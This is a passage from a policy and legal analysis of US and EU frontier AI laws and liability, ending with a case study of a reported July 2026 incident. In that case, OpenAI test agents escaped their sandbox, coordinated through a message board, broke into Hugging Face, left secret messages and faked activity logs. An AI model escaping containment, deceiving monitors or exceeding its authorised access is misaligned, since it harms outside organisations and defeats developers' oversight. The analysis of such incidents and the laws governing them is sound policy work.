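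The confidentiality is defensible because a report on how a model evaded its developer's monitoring could help someone else, but it means that only a few officials can notice if the summaries lack detail. The phrase "any assessment" also allows a developer to do very few assessments, as long as it hasn't promised more in its framework.

### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

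1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

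Under SB 53, only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied a company's best model, the company would have no duty to report it until somebody was hurt. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents did not trigger California's reporting rule.

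### Who would find out, and what it would cost

SB 53 does not give officials the right to inspect a model or rerun a test. The Attorney General has general powers of investigation but needs a reason to use them, which would most likely come from an employee.

The law therefore protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, the developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever reported the problem, and normally brief directors every quarter.

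The protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. For example, if an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who works on product speed and learns that the company skipped a biological evaluation is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it might not if the company had followed a bad framework and the engineer wanted to warn of a danger that broke no law. Outside evaluators have even weaker protection because the definition covers only employees.

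Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. False or misleading statements are exempt if they were honest mistakes and reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so if a company skips the same promised test for three models, the Attorney General could argue for three penalties.

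### A weak plan that the developer follows

A large developer that wants to spend as little as possible on testing could promise in its framework to give each new model 200 multiple-choice biology questions written by its own staff. It would treat the model as dangerous only if the model answered at least 95% correctly. To test for loss of control, employees would ask the model about its goals and note any alarming answers. The company would use outside evaluators "where appropriate". If a model crossed a threshold, the company would give it extra refusal training.

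The next model scores 93%. The company publishes a truthful summary, states that no outsider took part, and releases the model the same day. It has probably complied with SB 53.

The Attorney General could make two arguments. The first is that the framework is not a "compliant document", since a threshold that almost no model could cross doesn't help to identify dangerous capabilities. That reading is reasonable, but the law sets no minimum that a court could compare the threshold with. The second is that the company misled the public. This would be a good argument if the company had announced that its model posed no biological risk after its own scientists had warned that the questions were useless, but it would fail if the company had only reported, correctly, that the model scored below the threshold.

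Suppose a competitor's framework promises an eight-week laboratory trial with 150 novices, but the company stops the trial after four weeks to meet a launch date. It has learned far more about its model than the first company has, yet only the competitor faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less testing in future frameworks.

The weak framework still has some value because it is public. Customers, journalists and rival companies can see how little the first developer does. The developer can't secretly drop the question set, and if it raises the threshold to 98% it has to give a reason. A developer that has signed the EU code also has to run state-of-the-art evaluations on the same models, so it would save little by writing a poor framework for California. The law is likely to matter most when a company that already tests seriously wants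 to cut back without anyone noticing.

### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul.

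| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
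| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

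New York goes further in other respects. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. That might give New York's Attorney General a slightly better case against the company with the 200 questions, although a detailed account of a weak test could still satisfy the law. New York's office must also approve any alternative timetable for internal-use summaries.

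The office may matter more than the wording. It belongs to a department that regulates banks and insurers, and large frontier developers must pay the office's costs of administering the Act. They must also file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

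The office can also write rules. The Act expressly lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for much fuller test results than California does. Requiring developers to run a particular biological test would be a bigger step and would probably face a legal challenge.

### Illinois and Congress

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine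 regards the three state laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

Auditors would make it much harder for a company to claim falsely that it ran a test, but they would not necessarily object to a bad test. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", so the developer with the 200 questions could pass.

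Congress has not enacted comparable duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal requirements for frontier models with a three-year pre-emption (federal override) of state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

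The pair introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says it includes transparency duties and independent assessments for companies that invest heavily in AI research and development. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in comments published by Capitol Releases. Such a federal law could replace parts of SB 53 and still lead to more checking than California now requires. But the bill had not become law by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in force.

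In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress has to override the law, a court has to strike it down, or an agency has to displace it using power granted by Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt to restrain state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which is not one of the three frontier statutes.

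Developers therefore have to comply with SB 53 for now and prepare for New York's law, which takes effect in January. SB 53 makes some provision for federal rules to replace it. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead.

### Should the law prescribe the tests?

Defenders of transparency rules usually argue that AI changes too quickly for anything more specific. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for that reason. Recent test results support this argument, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. If California had written the best cyber test of September 2025 into SB 53, developers might now be paying to run a test that every new model would beat.

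Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) add in *Trust but Verify* that if legislators act before they have good evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for it, serious harm may come first. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so requiring them to disclose their methods lets the state learn from them before it chooses stricter rules.

Critics doubt that the state settled for disclosure on those grounds alone. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, trading away safety and liability provisions. Wiener now calls the narrower scope a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Another objection is that publication only changes a company's behaviour if a reader of the framework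 can act on it. A customer can switch to another company, but that doesn't help someone who lives near a laboratory where a novice is using the model to make a pathogen. The Attorney General also has no clear case if the company did what it promised.

The speed of change is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it does little to justify omitting a requirement that tests be good. The EU code's "state-of-the-art" standard names no test, and California could have adopted something similar without committing developers to the methods of 2025.

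Such a standard needs someone who can judge whether an evaluation was good enough. SB 53 mostly gives officials summaries to read, although Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as empowering government to verify companies' claims. The state's Office of Emergency Services is known more for responding to wildfires and earthquakes than for evaluating AI models. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide some of that expertise if legislators also let them judge whether a framework is adequate.

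## How lawsuits put a cost on skipped testing

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and individuals can't sue under Illinois's new law either, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. People harmed by a model have to rely on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. Damages under these claims grow with the harm and have no $1 million ceiling. A court can also decide whether a test was good enough, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do.

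### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to test a new model on a simulated hospital network before release. The test would cost $4 million, including the delay, and the developer cancels it to meet a launch date. Four months later a criminal gets past the model's refusals and tells it to extort money from a hospital group. The model carries out the attack by itself. The hospitals' computers go down, and 120 patients die or suffer serious injuries. One family sues the developer in an American state court and has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

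The family would first have to show that the developer owed a duty of care. American courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, but they are more reluctant to hold a company responsible for a criminal's actions. The family would argue that the developer created the danger by selling a capable hacking tool. The developer's safety framework would help the family, because a company that has published a plan for preventing AI cyberattacks can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee one.

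Even so, the family couldn't be confident of winning this point. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when AI agents cause harm or how careful their developers have to be. California's suit against OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion may set one.

To prove breach, the family must show that a reasonable company would have run the test. Under a well-known version of this standard, which Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company should take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If the test would have cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, it was worth $10 million, and the developer should have paid the $4 million. If it would have cut the chance by only one in a hundred thousand, it was worth $100,000, and skipping it was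 reasonable.

Nobody could establish those probabilities precisely, so experts would argue about what the test would have revealed and what other developers do. Cost would be a poor excuse for skipping the test if a suitable test range already existed, because each attempt on it costs little.

The family's case would be much stronger if the developer had run the test, watched the model break in and released it without better safeguards, because the jury would know that the developer had seen the danger. Releasing the model anyway might also justify punitive damages, which most states reserve for conduct such as malice or conscious disregard of a risk.

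Causation is probably the hardest part of a claim about a skipped test. A victim's family has to show that the test would have exposed the problem, that the developer would have responded, and that its response would have stopped the attacker. The developer could answer that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead. If the developer had run the test and ignored the result, the family would at least not have to guess what the test would have found. The developer could still be liable for harm a criminal caused, because courts often hold a company liable when the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless.

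In a lawsuit over biological harm, the defence could cite Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which AI didn't clearly help novices. The victims would reply that the trial tested outdated models.

Death and injury count as damage, but many American courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. A supplier that lost a month's sales because the hospitals couldn't place orders might recover nothing. Since many cyberattacks do mostly financial damage, liability makes the developer pay for only part of the losses.

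If the family's lawsuit survives its early stages, they can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath, an advantage that California's officials lack under SB 53.

### How a code or framework becomes evidence

In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or creates a presumption of it, if the law aimed to prevent that kind of harm. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the hospital test was in the developer's framework, the family could argue that cancelling it broke a safety law. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. Even if the court agreed, the family could still use the framework as evidence of what the company thought was sensible.

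The EU code could serve a similar purpose. An expert witness could point to its many signatories and to the 20 business days it suggests for most evaluations. An American court wouldn't have to follow the code, but a developer that spent three days on the same work would need to explain why.

Following the rules or common industry practice helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The developer with the 200 biology questions could therefore comply with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case.

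### Whether testing helps the people who sue

Some company lawyers would rather not have a record of dangerous test results. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about the Pinto car, shows why. Jurors learned that Ford's own crash tests had revealed weaknesses in the fuel system, and they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

But Ford got into trouble because it sold the car despite the tests. A company that tests, finds a problem and fixes it has a good defence, while one that never tests can still be liable for what a reasonable test would have shown. AISI or a competitor may also have found the problem already. The federal rules of evidence also stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement, such as a filter added after an incident, to prove earlier negligence.

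This reply works best when test results are clear. When experts disagree, as Anthropic's chemists did about Mythos 5.1, a plaintiff would read the most alarming score to the jury. A company that expects ambiguous results may test less, or run the work through its lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential, which could prevent engineers who need the findings from seeing them. Laws that require testing reduce this problem because companies can't legally choose not to test.

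### Product liability

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so a court would first have to accept that an AI model is a product. In many American states, a victim can then prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For example, a victim of an attack that used Anthropic's Mythos could point to Fable, its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, as the alternative. Anthropic would answer that vetted security researchers need the version with fewer safeguards.

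The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and the 2024 revision, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Testing still matters under the directive. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm, though lawyers may dispute whether the AI Act's testing duties count as such requirements.

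Where national law allows it, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so one that skipped an available test cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they control the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). That could matter a lot for AI companies because they usually run their models on servers they control and can change the safeguards at any time.

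The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and some loss of data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money an AI agent loses. In the hospital example, the injured patients could claim, but the hospitals couldn't use the directive to recover lost income. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so models already on sale stay under the old rules unless their developers modify them substantially.

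EU countries are not equally ready to apply the directive. In Germany, the new law will cover apps, software and AI from 9 December, and consumers will be able to claim for lost data, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reported. An EU directive doesn't normally give people rights against private companies until their country enacts it, so Austrian victims may have to wait for these rights.

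In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the AI incidents of 2026 revived the argument over liability, including liability for harm during testing. Product liability rules fit such harm awkwardly because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it hadn't yet put the product on the market. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still divided over new liability rules in October.

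### What the chatbot cases have decided

The best-known American cases concern harm to individual users, often teenagers. They offer little guidance on whether a developer would have to pay damages for harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack, but courts have begun to decide in them how older law applies to AI.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design but not the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

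In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It won partly because he hadn't shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. A family suing over a skipped evaluation would have to show this too.

Some plaintiffs already make testing part of their case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to a week so it could launch ahead of Google. Florida's Attorney General accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring internal and external safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

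### When the harm is larger than the company

In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it saves money because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. He concluded that society often needs both. The case for liability applies to AI developers because they know more than regulators, but so does the case for regulation, since the harms could be enormous and hard to trace.

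A company that can't pay the full damages is "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A testing programme would halve that chance. If the developer is liable for any harm, whether or not it was careless, the programme is worth ten times as much to society as to the developer:

| | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss |
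|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | $1 billion | $100 million |
| With the programme | $500 million | $50 million |
| Value of the programme | $500 million | $50 million |

If the programme costs $300 million, society should want the developer to run it, but a developer that considers only money would refuse. It also has no financial reason to make the disaster less severe unless it can bring the harm below $100 billion, because it loses everything if the harm is above that amount.

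A negligence rule can give a better result than this no-fault rule. Suppose the programme costs $80 million and a court would treat any developer that ran it as careful. Running it would spare the developer the whole $100 million expected loss, so the developer would pay for it. Under the no-fault rule, the programme would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would not run it. But the advantage of negligence depends on courts being able to tell good testing from bad.

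Some proposals for AI would remove the need to prove fault. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, treats frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts apply to blasting with explosives. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm even if it had followed industry practice. Victims would no longer have to show how the company made a safety decision, but they still couldn't collect more than the company had.

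### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, which he calls uninsurable. He wants courts to charge developers for the risk of these disasters by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

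The developer with $100 billion could leave $900 billion of the harm unpaid. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that is an expected loss of $900 million. Suppose releasing the model also carries a one-in-fifty chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The court would then set punitive damages at $45 billion, because a one-in-fifty chance of paying that amount costs the developer $900 million on average. Adding the $100 million the developer already expects to lose brings its expected cost to the full $1 billion.

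But if a near miss is ten times less likely, the punitive damages would have to be $450 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil acknowledged in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. One example is a misaligned model that behaves well until nobody can stop it. He also accepts that courts couldn't reasonably make a developer pay for the harm it causes by pushing rivals into a race.

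Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his shorter account of the proposal, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem. He would base the punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are correlated, so a small harm should attract much lower damages if a fix that prevented it would barely reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that correlation, which AI researchers themselves disagree about.

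American law is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss had done $500 million of damage, a $45 billion award would be 90 times as large. Weil calls his prescriptions controversial but says most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* says his wider framework also includes no-fault liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

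### Liability shields and the developers' positions

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have removed much of the pressure lawsuits put on developers to test their models. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. The bill defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

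The protocol had to include only a high-level summary of the company's tests and thresholds, so the developer with 200 biology questions could have qualified. Oddly, the bill would also have let the developer in the hospital case claim protection from a negligence suit if 120 patients were killed or seriously injured, but not if 99 were, unless the attack also did $1 billion of property damage.

The bill would also have accepted stronger commitments from developers that already had a similar protocol, either an agreement to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or one that let a federal agency evaluate their models. But it would have let developers choose the weaker route. The bill never passed, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

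Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In October, after the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, the company's head of federal affairs said the draft preserved state common law on liability and did not absolve companies. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) quotes this statement and criticises the draft as too weak. The five principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November concentrate on assessing risk, outside scrutiny and the pace of development, and do not include liability (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

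California's SB 813 proposed a different liability shield, for models certified by private bodies. The newsletter Material Tech objected that it would remove companies' main incentive to make a model safe before release. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted contain no comparable protection. Their "safe harbours" are for companies that comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

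Federal proposals conflict on when developers should be liable. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. The law firm Proskauer called this "something like a liability shield". But the framework would still let states enforce general laws against developers, including negligence law. In the hospital case, the developer would blame the criminal and the family would blame the cancelled test, and the framework doesn't make clear who should win. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, also in March, would have let people sue developers both for negligence and under no-fault rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

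Eastland reported that by October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability but rejects its use as an argument against regulation. Shavell's analysis supports him, because a developer that can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe needs some reason besides liability to test for the risk.

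## A test of the rules: the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Because no criminal or customer was involved to share the blame, the case shows how the law treats misaligned behaviour during testing.

### The intrusion

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. That wasn't careless in itself, since the EU code also calls for giving evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. But once the filters are off, outsiders depend on the test environment and the people monitoring it to protect them.

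The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI meant them to have no internet access, but they found a way out and, by OpenAI's account, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the intruders between 9 and 13 July and estimates that they spent two and a half days inside its systems. Both figures come from EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

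Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the Anthropic cases described earlier, the company had connected the models to the internet by mistake, which a developer can prevent cheaply by checking the connection before a test starts. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier meant to contain them. That is harder to prevent, because the developer needs an environment strong enough to contain a model whose hacking ability it is still trying to measure.

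### Why SB 53 did not apply

The intrusion closely fits part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so the intrusion doesn't qualify as three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared its conditions with the facts known in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the evaluation was arguably not designed to make them do so. They thought the hardest condition to meet was showing increased catastrophic risk, since the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody. They concluded that OpenAI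 arguably had no duty to report.

KQED gives a different reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't clearly support this. It excludes deception in a test designed to produce deception, such as an exercise that tempts a model to switch off its own monitoring, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

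State officials agreed that OpenAI didn't have to report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

But later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with the research group Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring, so the remaining dispute is about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that one break-in without casualties is very little evidence about disasters. The counterargument is that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack while some falsified records,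 which makes a larger attack more plausible. The wording alone doesn't settle the question, and the developer makes the initial judgment.

 Because SB 53 leaves the question open, a developer that would rather stay quiet can choose the narrow reading.

The state would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically. Their laws would therefore have left the same gap.

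According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If loss of control was one of the narrowed categories, the earlier wording would have covered the intrusion. Senator Wiener believes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered it too.

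### OpenAI's request to extend the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

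OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and the word "could" means it would also cover conduct that hadn't yet caused harm. But the definition requires a risk to confidential information. If an agent shut down a hospital's network without exposing any patient records, the developer could argue that there was no such risk.

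The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request, which OpenAI made ten days before the session ended. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the intrusion by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

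### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

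The state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. OpenAI had given assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, the company did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

Hugging Face is one of several alleged victims. According to EconoTimes, the state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and made roughly 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki in May and June. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents, so the total could include both serious attacks and minor escapes.

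The alleged refusal matters because outside investigators had also examined only part of what happened. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose what it knew in May, which may be the most important evidence in the case.

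### Why the state used older laws

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its safety framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. A false assurance about the security of a test environment could violate that law even if nobody had reason to fear a catastrophe.

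A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, property or comfort of a whole community. The state argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. In economists' terms, the state is suing over an externality. OpenAI could answer that it harmed a few identifiable organisations and that the danger to everyone else is speculative. The nuisance claim looks like the more novel of the two, since judges would have to apply an old doctrine to software tests.

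The state wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and the surrender of profits from those practices. The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts:

| If the court counted one violation for each | Number | Penalty at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
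| Recorded action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million |

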